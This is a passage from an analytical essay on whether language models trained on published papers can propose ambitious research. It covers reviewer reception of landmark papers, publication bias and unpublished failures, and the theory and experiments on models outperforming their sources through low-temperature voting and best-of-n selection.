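Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra computing power mostly on larger models. A developer following their formulas with ten times as much computing power would train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's later work on a model called Chinchilla recommended increasing model size and training text at about the same rate, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines the conflict between the two results. Kaplan and colleagues' specific advice did not last as well as their general finding that developers can predict how much better a larger model will be before they pay to train it.

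Four months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) cited these trends as a reason to expect that a larger model would be better at learning a task from its prompt. The researchers built GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and tested it on more than two dozen datasets. For each task, they put an instruction in the prompt, often with 10 to 100 worked examples, instead of training the model further.

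On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 71.2% correctly, a record for systems that cannot look anything up. On CoQA, where each passage comes with a series of questions, it scored 85.0, while the best specially trained system scored above 90. Brown and colleagues claimed only that GPT-3 was "sometimes" competitive with such systems. Their main claim was that larger models are much better at picking up a task from a prompt. The paper is still important for that claim because people now use language models mostly by describing what they want.

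### How reviewers received them

*Attention is All you Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, received favorable reviews at NeurIPS. All three reviewers mentioned its state-of-the-art translation results. One called it a clear accept and expected it to have a significant impact on language processing almost instantly, but also thought that "none of the underlying techniques here are strikingly novel in themselves". This reviewer saw the achievement as combining known parts and getting the details right. A reviewer with less foresight could have called the paper incremental based on the same observation.

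NeurIPS's reviewers were less enthusiastic about *Generative Adversarial Nets*. One recommended acceptance but found the work "quite preliminary" and the experiments basic. Another thought it might not yet be strong enough for the conference, and complained that the results were hard to judge without direct comparisons to the state of the art. The third wanted more results on real tasks or datasets. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that recent papers on similar models had used datasets no more advanced than theirs. The conference accepted the paper, but complaints like these could lead an author to prefer a project that ends with a clear win on a benchmark.

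*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, divided its NeurIPS reviewers. One called it a seminal paper and recommended it for the best paper award. Another thought it lacked scientific contributions and found the improvements "not that surprising", since the model used more data, parameters and computing power. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its strong experimental findings, but the meta-review explaining the decision described the contribution as largely engineering.

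The reception outside the conference was also mixed. Nostalgebraist criticised the GPT-3 paper in a post on LessWrong, *GPT-3 a disappointing paper*. A defender replied that Nostalgebraist just wanted other experiments and found the usual benchmarks tedious, and compared Nostalgebraist to a difficult peer reviewer.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013), the first paper on word2vec, is a documented case of rejection. Word2vec represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. The paper proposed two ways to learn these lists, and reported that they were much more accurate than earlier methods and could process 1.6 billion words in less than a day. It also claimed state-of-the-art results, though on a test set created for the paper.

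CIIRC, the Czech institute where Mikolov leads a research team, quotes him as saying that ICLR rejected this paper in 2013. He said the rejection made him think about "how difficult it is for reviewers to predict the future impact of research papers". Mikolov and colleagues still presented it at ICLR that year as a workshop poster. A record score evidently did not guarantee acceptance, and Goodfellow and colleagues' paper was accepted without a convincing one.

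A second word2vec paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, did better. Its abstract sounds very incremental, offering "several improvements" that made a method published earlier that year faster and more accurate. One of its NeurIPS reviewers wrote, "This is a good paper." Ten years later it won the conference's Test of Time Award, which honours papers for their lasting influence. By then it had more than 40,000 citations, according to CIIRC.

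### Why famous papers alone can mislead

AlexNet, ResNet, the Transformer and BERT all became well known partly because of record benchmark scores. Concluding from these successes that benchmark papers are a good route to a breakthrough would be a selection error, because it ignores all the benchmark papers that did not produce one.

Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers and 10 of them turn out to be breakthroughs. Researchers presented 6 of the 10 as benchmark gains. Whether that is a good sign depends on how many of the 10,000 made the same kind of claim:

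| Papers presented as benchmark gains | Breakthroughs among them | Breakthroughs among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6 in 3,000 (0.20%) | 4 in 7,000 (0.06%) |
| 6,000 | 6 in 6,000 (0.10%) | 4 in 4,000 (0.10%) |
| 9,000 | 6 in 9,000 (0.07%) | 4 in 1,000 (0.40%) |

The ten breakthroughs are the same in every row. If 3,000 papers claimed benchmark gains, a paper that claimed them was more than three times as likely as other papers to become a breakthrough. If 6,000 did, it was equally likely, and if 9,000 did, it was less likely. Even in the most favourable case, 2,994 of the 3,000 benchmark papers did not become breakthroughs.

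Choosing between the rows requires a count of how many ordinary papers mainly claim a benchmark gain, which is still missing. Generative adversarial networks and scaling laws likewise cannot show that researchers should avoid benchmarks, because plenty of forgotten papers also proposed new frameworks or measured trends.

Successful papers can look much like the rest when they first appear. For example, another paper from the 2013 NeurIPS conference also proposed an efficient way to learn lists of numbers that represent words. In the reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer praised it as well executed and said it beat the state of the art with a simple method, but found little new in it. A reviewer could have said much the same in 2013 about the second word2vec paper, which later won the Test of Time Award.

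### A fairer comparison

A fair test would compare every Test of Time winner from a few large conferences with 50 random papers from the same conference and year as that winner. The year matters because fashions in writing change, as Oh's count of abstracts showed.

Readers would then record each paper's main claim from its abstract and introduction, following rules written in advance. A benchmark gain would be one category, and others might be a new dataset, an explanation, a theorem or a new kind of task. Two people should read each paper independently, to measure how often they disagree about the category. Ideally they would not know which papers had won, but most machine learning researchers would recognise the Transformer's abstract from its first few lines, so the study might need to remove the names of methods or use readers from another field.

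Birhane and colleagues' study can't show whether less successful papers made different claims, because it covered only highly cited ones.

The test would also have little statistical power, because conferences give so few of these awards. NeurIPS accepted 3,540 papers in 2023 (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*) but gave one Test of Time Award. If 12 of 20 winners had claimed benchmark gains, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share would be about 39% to 78%, so only a large difference from ordinary papers would be convincing. Adding runners-up or the most cited papers would help, although citations also favour methods that later papers use as a baseline. A sample of accepted papers would also leave out rejected ones, such as the first word2vec paper.

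*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, which won the first ICLR Test of Time Award, is an example of what such a study might find at the other extreme. Its abstract, reprinted in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICLR2024 test of time and outstanding paper award winners* (2024), opens with the question of how to do efficient inference and learning in a certain class of probabilistic models. ICLR (2024) wrote that the paper's lasting value is "rooted in its elegance".

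Together with the papers described above, this makes ten. They can illustrate the sorting, but not the answer, because fame was the reason for picking them:

| Main claim | Papers |
|---|---|
| Clearly a gain on existing benchmarks | AlexNet, Transformer, BERT |
| Debatable | ResNet, both word2vec papers |
| Clearly something else | Generative adversarial networks, scaling laws, GPT-3, *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* |

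It is debatable whether ResNet is a benchmark-improvement paper, because it also demonstrated a puzzling problem with training deep networks and tested a remedy, though it left the problem's cause for later work. The first word2vec paper claimed a record on a new test set, and the second mostly improved on the first. Between three and six of the ten are benchmark-improvement papers, depending on how one classifies these cases.

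A keyword count like Oh's would miss ResNet, whose abstract never uses the phrase "state-of-the-art", and would wrongly include GPT-3.

### What a model could learn from the form of a paper

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017. It removed the word-by-word processing from a translation system, relied on attention alone, and tested the result on the standard English–German benchmark. If a language model had proposed the same work early that year, someone sorting proposals by form would have filed it under benchmark improvements, and might have cited it as evidence that the model lacked ambition.

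A model that learned to write benchmark-improvement proposals could therefore still propose productive work, so the number of proposals that promise a better score is alone weak evidence of timid ideas. Better evidence is how much the proposed method differs from existing ones and whether it could be useful beyond the benchmark. But the Transformer's success doesn't mean that a typical benchmark proposal is promising. If a model learned only the form of these proposals, and breakthroughs were as rare as in the table above, it might write a thousand of them for every one that led to a breakthrough.

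A paper's form also gives a model little help in recognising a breakthrough. BERT set records on eleven tasks, and the ResNet experiment isolated the effect of a single idea. Kaiming He's and Ashish Vaswani's teams also expected their methods to work in other areas. These features might be useful signs of an important paper, but choosing them by looking at famous papers repeats the selection error. Many forgotten papers probably also tested a method on several datasets and ended with plans to apply it elsewhere.

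A current language model has an advantage over the reviewers of 2013 or 2017 because its training text includes thousands of later papers that build on the Transformer. It has no such advantage when judging a new proposal, because nobody has written papers that build on it yet.

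## What published papers leave out

A paper describes work that its authors finished and thought reviewers might accept. Training a language model on papers therefore exposes it to the results of research but to little of how researchers reached them.

### The missing history of the chart paper

Suppose the invented chart team worked for a year. In January its members read 200 of the old system's wrong answers, looking for something to study, and noticed that the system often answered confidently even when they hid the chart. They spent two months trying to find out why, then gave up without an explanation. From April they tried fourteen changes to the system. The paper includes only the three that raised the score.

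A model trained only on the paper might propose any of the eleven failed changes, because it never learned that they don't work. It would also have learned something about when to stop from a record of the two wasted months, especially if another team later solved the problem and showed that stopping was a mistake. The reading in January shows how researchers find problems, and leaving it out may matter most for ambition, because the paper begins with the problem already chosen.

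Some papers keep part of this history. The ResNet paper, for example, opened with the failure of very deep networks, although Kaiming He and colleagues had already found a fix.

Papers can also change the order of events. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019), whose title refers to "hypothesising after the results are known", points out that deep learning researchers often run experiments without first stating a hypothesis, and that nobody expects them to state one. If the chart team discovered by accident in November that cropping helped, its introduction could still present cropping as the original idea. A model trained on thousands of such introductions could learn that researchers usually start with the right idea.

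### How many failures disappear

Publication bias is the tendency for successful results to be published and failures to be left out. Measuring it requires a list of studies that includes the unpublished ones. In *Publication bias in the social sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) used such a list of 221 survey experiments from a US programme. The programme reviews proposals strictly before running them, so poor design was unlikely to explain why a study never appeared. According to EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary for science editors, 20% of the studies with null results appeared in print, compared with about 60% of those with strong results.

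Most of the difference arose before any editor was involved. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. Franco and colleagues found that strong results were 60 percentage points more likely to be written up, which implies that researchers wrote up nearly all of them. Once written up, null and strong results had similar chances of publication, at roughly 60% and 65%.

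Fanelli (2012), in *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries*, had a much broader scope but a weaker method. He examined over 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 whose authors said they had tested a hypothesis. The share reporting support for it rose from about 70% in 1990 to more than 80% after 1999, peaking at 88.6% in 2005. Fanelli had no record of unpublished studies, so he could not rule out that researchers had become better at choosing hypotheses. The trend is also open to dispute, because *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* reports that negative results are increasing rapidly too.

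A comparison in psychology makes it less likely that such high shares of positive results are due to luck. Some journals offer registered reports, which they agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Lee cites a study by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, so publication bias may not explain the whole gap.

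This bias could make a literature look less ambitious than the research behind it, because ambitious projects presumably fail more often. Suppose researchers start 100 safe projects and 100 ambitious ones, and publish 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures:

| | Safe projects | Ambitious projects |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 100 | 100 |
| Succeeded | 60 | 10 |
| Published successes | 36 | 6 |
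| Published failures | 8 | 18 |
| Share of all papers | 65% | 35% |

Half of the projects were ambitious, but only about a third of the papers are. If researchers published no failures, the ambitious share would fall to 6 papers in 42, or 14%. A model that imitated this literature perfectly would propose ambitious projects less often than the researchers did.

### Machine learning's unpublished failures

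Nobody seems to have followed a complete set of machine learning projects the way Franco and colleagues followed survey experiments. In *Position*, a 2024 paper calling for machine learning to embrace negative results, Florian Karl and colleagues argue from experience that researchers often abandon a new method if it does not beat the state of the art.

Karl and colleagues think a new method that fails to beat existing ones is harder to publish than evidence that an existing method performs worse than people expected. A famous example of such evidence is a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on vanishing gradients, a problem in which the signal that trains a neural network fades as it passes back through many steps. If they are right, the literature is especially short of examples of new ideas that didn't work, which a model would need when proposing new ideas of its own.

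Karl et al. and *HARK Side of Deep Learning* also argue that the reluctance to publish negative results discourages risky projects, but neither measures the effect.

Lee describes a review by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim of 82 articles in one small area, the use of machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In 93% of the articles, the authors claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines, such as a standard method that could easily have run faster. That leaves about 16 of the 82 articles with a claim to have beaten a strong baseline. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. Other areas of machine learning could be better or worse.

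The "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB) workshops try to collect the missing results. The 2020 call for papers included a track for unexpected failures of new approaches. Authors did not have to explain the failure if they could show why it was interesting, but they did need rigorous results and a critique of their own method. The organisers invited negative results about large language models for the 2026 edition and said that sharing them "prevents teams from retracing unproductive paths".

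These workshops are useful but can't cover much, because a failure has to be both surprising and carefully written up to be included. Most of the chart team's eleven failed changes would not qualify. There is also an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning, but Karl and colleagues reported little recent activity there.

### What models gain from failed experiments

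The best-known evidence that unpublished failures are useful comes from chemistry. Alexander Norquist's laboratory at Haverford College makes crystals from mixtures of metal compounds and organic molecules. Norquist told the college that a paper on five new compounds describes five reactions, though finding them may have taken a hundred. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia, Norquist and colleagues copied the failed reactions out of old notebooks and trained a machine learning model to predict which recipes would work. Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016) reports that the data covered nearly 4,000 experiments, including published successes.

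They then tested the model on organic ingredients it had not seen. Its recommended reactions succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those experienced chemists chose, according to ChemistryViews.

This shows that a model can make good use of old failures, but not how much they contributed to its performance. Raccuglia and colleagues compared the model with chemists, not with a similar model trained without the failures. The chemists had presumably seen many failures themselves, so the model's advantage may have come from combining thousands of results more consistently. The model was also a specialised program for classifying reactions, not a language model.

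Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, came closer to a direct test. They began with a language model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction, which had learned from reactions in US patents. They gave it further training on a narrow class of reactions in two ways. Fine-tuning used only successful reactions. Reinforcement learning also used 748 unsuccessful ones, which helped a second program learn to recognise good predictions and reward them. The table gives the accuracy on successful reactions that the model had not seen:

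| Successes available for training | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, fine-tuning on successes alone did not improve the model, while the method that used failures helped a little. With 220, fine-tuning on successes alone was better. This is plausible because a success gives the model the right answer, while a failure rules out only one wrong answer. On a second dataset, from real laboratory experiments, the method that used failures did better in both cases, by 3.4 points when successes were scarce and 1.4 when they were plentiful.

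The comparison is still imperfect because the training method changed along with the data. But this is the only one of these studies that deliberately added failures to a language model's training and measured the result. Ambitious research may resemble the case with 22 successes, since breakthroughs are rare. But every reaction in the first dataset had a known right answer, and a research proposal doesn't have one. Toniato and colleagues also warn that some failures are uninformative. Near misses help the model, but it learns very little from ingredients paired with a random, unrelated product.

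### Missed anomalies and missing null hypotheses

Two other studies fit the idea that leaving failures out of papers harms models, but neither varied what the models learned from. The smaller one, *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (Ding and Li, 2025), asked ChatGPT-4 to solve a simplified version of a problem whose solution won a Nobel Prize. It had to work out how three genes, P, I and O, control the production of an enzyme in the bacterium *E. coli*. ChatGPT-4 designed experiments, and one of the researchers ran them in a simulated laboratory and reported the results to it.

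In this laboratory, the P gene did nothing. ChatGPT-4 assumed that the gene switched on production, as in the textbook account, and kept this hypothesis when the results did not support it. It proposed all 5 hypotheses at once, then all 12 experiments, and revised none of them. People who did the same task in a 1997 study produced 14 hypotheses on average and scored 1.67 out of 4. ChatGPT-4 scored 1 on two consecutive days.

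Bisht and colleagues attribute this to the lack of failed tests in the training text, and conclude that a model cannot learn from such text when to abandon a hypothesis. Ding and Li themselves blame a lack of curiosity and imagination. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT-4 had already learned the published answer. The P gene does matter in real bacteria, and ChatGPT-4 also lost credit for giving the textbook description of the O gene as a place where another molecule binds. Adding failures to its training text might not have stopped it from relying on the textbook answer. The study also covers only two sessions with a model from 2024, and the human scores varied so widely that a score of 1 was not unusual.

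In the larger study, Bao and colleagues found that all 26 of their models proposed null hypotheses less often than human authors did. They began with 121,640 recent preprints. A text classifier that was 99.5% accurate in tests counted the null hypotheses. The 6,749 scientists who took part instead rated the models' ideas for qualities such as novelty and feasibility.

Bao and colleagues blame unpublished null results, but they did not test this by training models on text with different amounts of them. Their explanation has some support, because human researchers learn from much the same literature yet propose null hypotheses more often than models do, perhaps because they remember their own failed experiments. Post-training could also be a cause. The study provides little evidence about machine learning in particular, because it left out the preprint server that hosts most machine learning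 papers, partly because many papers in computing and mathematics do not test hypotheses in the usual scientific sense.

They also searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of the papers in medicine and 77% in social science made no null claim. The share had been falling but rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing alone does not show that language models caused the change. If they did cause it, future models could learn from papers with even fewer null results.

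### Failures that do reach the training text

Language models read much more than published papers, and some of that other text describes failures:

| Source | What it records | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected submissions | Work that reviewers did not want | Projects that nobody wrote up |
| Software issue trackers | Programs that crash or give wrong results | Reasons why a research idea was poor |
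| Training logbooks | Unstable training and attempts to fix it | How the team chose what to build |
| Theses | Some experiments that led nowhere | Projects dropped very early |
| Forums | Informal reports that something did not work | Enough detail to trust the report |

Rejected papers also usually report successes, but ones that reviewers found unconvincing or unimportant. If ICLR rejected the chart paper, the paper would still claim a gain of 1.6 points and omit the eleven changes that failed. ICLR leaves rejected submissions online with their reviews, and more than 14,000 submissions were not accepted in 2026, by the counts in IMC's *Reflections on ICLR 2026* (2026). A model could learn from the reviews what reviewers dislike, and sometimes why a claimed gain is false.

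Logbooks are rarer than published papers but more revealing. In 2022 Meta released the logbook its engineers kept while training the language model OPT-175B. It describes hardware failures, unstable training and the engineers' decisions to restart with different settings. This is useful evidence about when to stop a training run, though not about when to give up on a research question.

These sources probably cover engineering failures fairly well and abandoned research directions badly. When someone describes an abandoned project, the account may be one forum post among thousands of papers that report success. The exploration that comes before a research question is probably the hardest to find, because much of it happens in conversation or in someone's head.

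AI companies' own research agents may be a better source of failed experiments. Software can save every experiment an agent runs, including its code and result, so nobody has to decide whether a failure is worth writing up. Most null results in Franco and colleagues' study were never written up. A company could use these saved records to train its next model on thousands of failures that no outsider has seen.

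But these records contain only what the agents tried. Andrej Karpathy's research agent mostly tuned settings when he gave it no specific instructions. Another model could learn a lot about settings from its failures, but almost nothing about ambitious projects. An agent that starts with a score to improve also leaves no record of how to find a question. Companies could change this by asking agents to explore more freely and saving the records, but outsiders can't tell how much they already do this.

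### Databases of null results

Several papers in 2026 proposed ways to record failures for AI systems to use. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, wants databases of null results to be a standard part of AI scientists' training material and developers to disclose what their models learned from. Chauhan measures the problem with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that are true or survive replication. In psychology, Chauhan puts these shares at 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points.

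Chauhan also estimates that AI systems could multiply the distortion by 2.18 when they search for papers, summarise them and judge the results. The figure is the product of three assumed factors, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, so it illustrates how small biases could build up but does not measure any real system.

Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository where researchers would register every AI-generated hypothesis in advance. This could reveal abandoned projects as well as failed ones, because a hypothesis with no reported result would remain visible. Yuheng Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, goes further, proposing that laboratories automatically record experiments, including unexplained observations that do not seem useful yet. This would preserve some of the exploration that comes before a question, but not the reasoning behind it unless researchers recorded that too.

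Lee warns against publishing every unsuccessful attempt and suggests sorting failures into three types: flawed methods, sound experiments with negative results, and cases where nobody can tell which it was. Many machine learning failures would belong to the last type. A new method may fail because the idea is bad or because its inventors chose poor settings, and finding out which can take more work than the original experiment.

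The practical problem is persuading people to contribute. Haverford's chemists put their reactions online in 2016 and hoped that other laboratories would add theirs, but a busy researcher gains little from documenting a failure. Lee accepts that "a failure publication system that no one uses solves nothing". Automatic recording would reduce the work, but companies would still have reasons to keep useful failures secret.

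Lee also admits that the benefit for language models is unproven, and proposes two experiments. The first would ask models to estimate how likely each of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials was to succeed, using only what was known at the start. The trials would need to have ended after the models were trained, since the results might otherwise be in their training data. The second would add records of failed trials to the prompt and check whether the predictions improve. That would show whether models can use such records, but not whether a lack of failures in the training text caused their mistakes.

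Neither experiment would test ambition, and a database of failures could make models more cautious. In the 1990s, such a database would have contained many failed attempts to train deep neural networks, and a model that learned only that they had failed might have advised against trying again. Bengio and colleagues' paper on vanishing gradients was more useful than a record of failures because it explained what was going wrong, which gave later researchers a specific problem to solve.

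## Whether an imitator can do better than its sources

A model trained by imitation can sometimes outperform every source it imitated. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Transcendence* with a proof and a chess experiment, and they call it transcendence. If it happened with research ideas, a model trained on papers could learn what is common in the literature and still choose better projects than the people who wrote it.

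### Why an exact imitator cannot beat the best expert

The theory starts with k experts who all face the same kinds of situation, such as chess positions. In each position, an expert has some probability of making each possible move, and each move earns a reward. The expert's score R is the average reward over all the positions in a test. The training data mix the experts' moves in equal amounts, and transcendence means that

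R(model) > the largest of R(1), R(2), …, R(k)

Suppose the model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern. The pretraining objective then has one best solution, which is to give each move the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. Expected reward is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so the model's score is an average too:

R(model) = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(k)] / k

An exact imitator of several players performs at their average, so it can't do better than the best of them. If three players find the best move in 50%, 60% and 70% of positions, the imitator finds it in 60%.

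This proof assumes that the software samples from the model's probabilities without changing them and that every expert supplies an equal share of the data in every situation. Transcendence becomes possible if either assumption fails.

### How a low temperature turns imitation into a vote

In most software, a sampling temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely choice approaches 100%. For an exact imitator, that is the choice with the most support across all the experts, as if they had voted.

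Suppose that in every position 40% of players find the right move, 30% play one wrong move and 30% play another. The players who go wrong vary from position to position, so each player is right 40% of the time.

| Temperature | How often the imitator is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| Near 0 | 100% |

At the lowest temperature the imitator is always right, although each player is right less than half of the time. The imitator picks the most common move, so the right move only has to be more common than any single mistake.

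An imitator can do better than its source even when it learns from a single expert. If a player usually makes the best move but sometimes picks a move at random, the best move is still the most common one in the data, and sampling at a low temperature removes the random ones.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if always making the most common choice would beat the best expert.

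### Chess models rated above the players they imitated

To test this, they trained three small models on games from the website Lichess, where about a billion were played between January and October 2023. The first model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, the second on players up to 1300, and the third on players up to 1500. The training text contained the moves and result of each game, but not the board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

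At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the best players it was trained on.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player plays reasonably until making one serious blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so a vote among them removes many blunders.

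The researchers attribute the third model's result to a lack of variety in its training data. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes such mistakes. The moves in the 1500 data were less varied than those in the other two sets, but the researchers could measure this only in common positions, which are mostly openings and endings. A model of this size may also be unable to play much better than 1500 without seeing the board.

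Lower temperatures also helped several language models answer reading-comprehension questions. But Zhang and colleagues say they have shown only a way to remove errors. Their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### When the most common choice is the least valuable

Choosing a research project can work in the opposite way. Suppose researchers choose a small tweak to an existing method 60% of the time, an extension to a new setting 30% of the time, and an ambitious question 10% of the time. A tweak is worth 1 unit, an extension 2, and an ambitious question 12 on average, because most fail but a few are extremely valuable. An imitator's results again depend on the temperature:

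| Temperature | Tweak | Extension | Ambitious question | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 1.43 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

If every researcher chooses projects in these proportions, each averages 2.4. The faithful imitator does equally well, and the imitator at a low temperature does worse.

Voting works the same way here as in the chess example, but there the most common move was the best one, and here the most common project is the least valuable. Voting removes independent errors but strengthens shared habits. Nothing pushes chess players towards the same blunder, while researchers make similar choices because they face similar reviewers and career incentives. If most papers skip a proper ablation, a majority vote among the researchers who wrote them will favour skipping it too.

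The conclusion depends on the values in this example, which are invented. If extensions and ambitious questions were worth less on average than tweaks, researchers would be right to prefer tweaks, and a low temperature would improve the model's choices. So part of the disagreement about unambitious models is about whether researchers are too cautious.

The example also treats a proposal as a single choice. A real model generates it one token at a time, and picking the most probable token at every step does not necessarily produce the most common kind of project.

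### How shared errors limit a vote

Statisticians can estimate how much shared errors weaken a vote. If N votes have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts by a model at a mathematics problem count as only 2.6, as *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) points out. Adding more attempts hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3 votes in this case.

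Extra votes do harm on questions that most voters get wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof that if a model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, voting over more samples will eventually always choose the wrong answer. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that the error rate therefore cannot fall below the share of situations in which most voters are wrong, however many voters there are.

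*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a test question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed many correct answers that some of the models had given.

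### Selecting the right expert and combining knowledge

An imitator can also beat its sources in ways that do not require independent errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform its sources, one of which is by cancelling out their errors. The researchers tested all three on an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts each knew some of the facts and wrote paragraphs about them. The researchers then trained language models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete facts.

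| Route | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling errors | The experts make different mistakes | With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right |
| Selecting the right expert | Experts write more about what they know | With enough experts who each knew 10% of the facts, or even 1%, the model was almost perfect |
| Combining knowledge | The facts fit together in a regular way, and the training text has enough examples of combining them | On questions that no expert could answer, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule |

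Cancelling errors again required a low temperature. At the standard temperature, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

Selecting the right expert can work even when the imitator samples faithfully, if the experts supply unequal shares of the data on each subject. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 50%. If they write equal amounts about both subjects, an exact imitator also scores 50%. But if each writes 90% of the text about their own field, the imitator scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

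This route could help with research proposals, since people who publish on a topic usually know more about it than people who don't. A model could combine the technical knowledge of hundreds of specialists. But it would become more ambitious only if ambitious researchers wrote most of the text on a topic, or if something in the request pointed to their work.

Combining knowledge seems a more promising way to produce new ideas. In the experiment, one expert might know who wrote a film and another which award that writer had won, so neither alone could say which award the film's writer had won. The score of 34% required all 80,000 available examples of combined facts. Varying the wording of the other training text raised it to 37%.

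Letting the model write down the connecting fact before answering raised the score much more, to above 60%. Abreu and colleagues explain that this splits a question nobody could answer into two questions, each of which some expert could answer. A language model that reasons at length could connect findings from separate fields in a similar way. Bisht and colleagues accepted that models can make such connections.

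The experiment is still far from research, because every question had a known answer and followed a pattern the model had practised. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three routes do not cover what they call skill discovery.

### Choosing the best of several samples

A model that usually proposes tweaks can still be useful if someone chooses well among its proposals. Suppose it writes ten proposals in the same proportions as the researchers, and a perfect judge picks the most valuable kind available:

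- With probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65.1%, at least one proposal is ambitious, and the choice is worth 12 on average.
- With probability 0.9^10 − 0.6^10, or 34.3%, none is ambitious but at least one is an extension, worth 2.
- With probability 0.6^10, or 0.6%, all ten are tweaks, worth 1.

The average is about 8.5, more than three times the value of a single proposal. This judge only has to recognise what kind of project each proposal is. A judge who could also predict which ambitious questions will succeed would do even better.

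A worse judge gains much less from the same ten proposals:

| Judge | Average value |
|---|---|
| Always picks the most valuable kind | 8.5 |
| Flags 90% of ambitious proposals but also 10% of the others, then picks a flagged one at random | 6.0 |
| Picks at random | 2.4 |
| Prefers the most familiar kind | 1.0 |

So a judge with the same habits as the literature is worse than no judge at all.

Asking for more proposals can't fully make up for mistakes in judging. With unlimited proposals, the perfect judge's average would rise to 12. The average for the judge with the 90% and 10% rates would never exceed 6.7, because half the proposals it flags are not ambitious. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind and warns that asking a judge to check again may not help, since a judge that makes a mistake once tends to repeat it.

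Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the cost of bad judging on 512 school mathematics problems. A small language model answered each problem 32 times. Hou then picked one answer per problem with the help of a program that checks answers, and deliberately reversed some of its verdicts:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Checker that is always right | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
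| Majority vote, without a checker | 45.5% |
| Checker with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| One answer, with no selection | 20.9% |

Reversing one verdict in ten eliminated 43% of the possible gain. A checker that looked only at the format of answers was useless, at 21.3%, and a judge who is swayed by a research proposal's polish might do no better.

Research proposals have no set of correct answers to check against, and even the experienced researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues often disagreed about them. Their disagreements suggest that a near-perfect judge of research is hard to find, although they are not the same as Hou's random errors.

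A judge also can't choose something the model never produced. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examined questions that three models had each answered 16 times. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time. If one proposal in 1,000 were ambitious, someone would need about 700 proposals for an even chance of seeing one. Sampling on that scale can produce rare successes, but *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that majority voting and an AI judge both fell well short of a perfect selector as the number of samples grew.

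### Imitating only the better work

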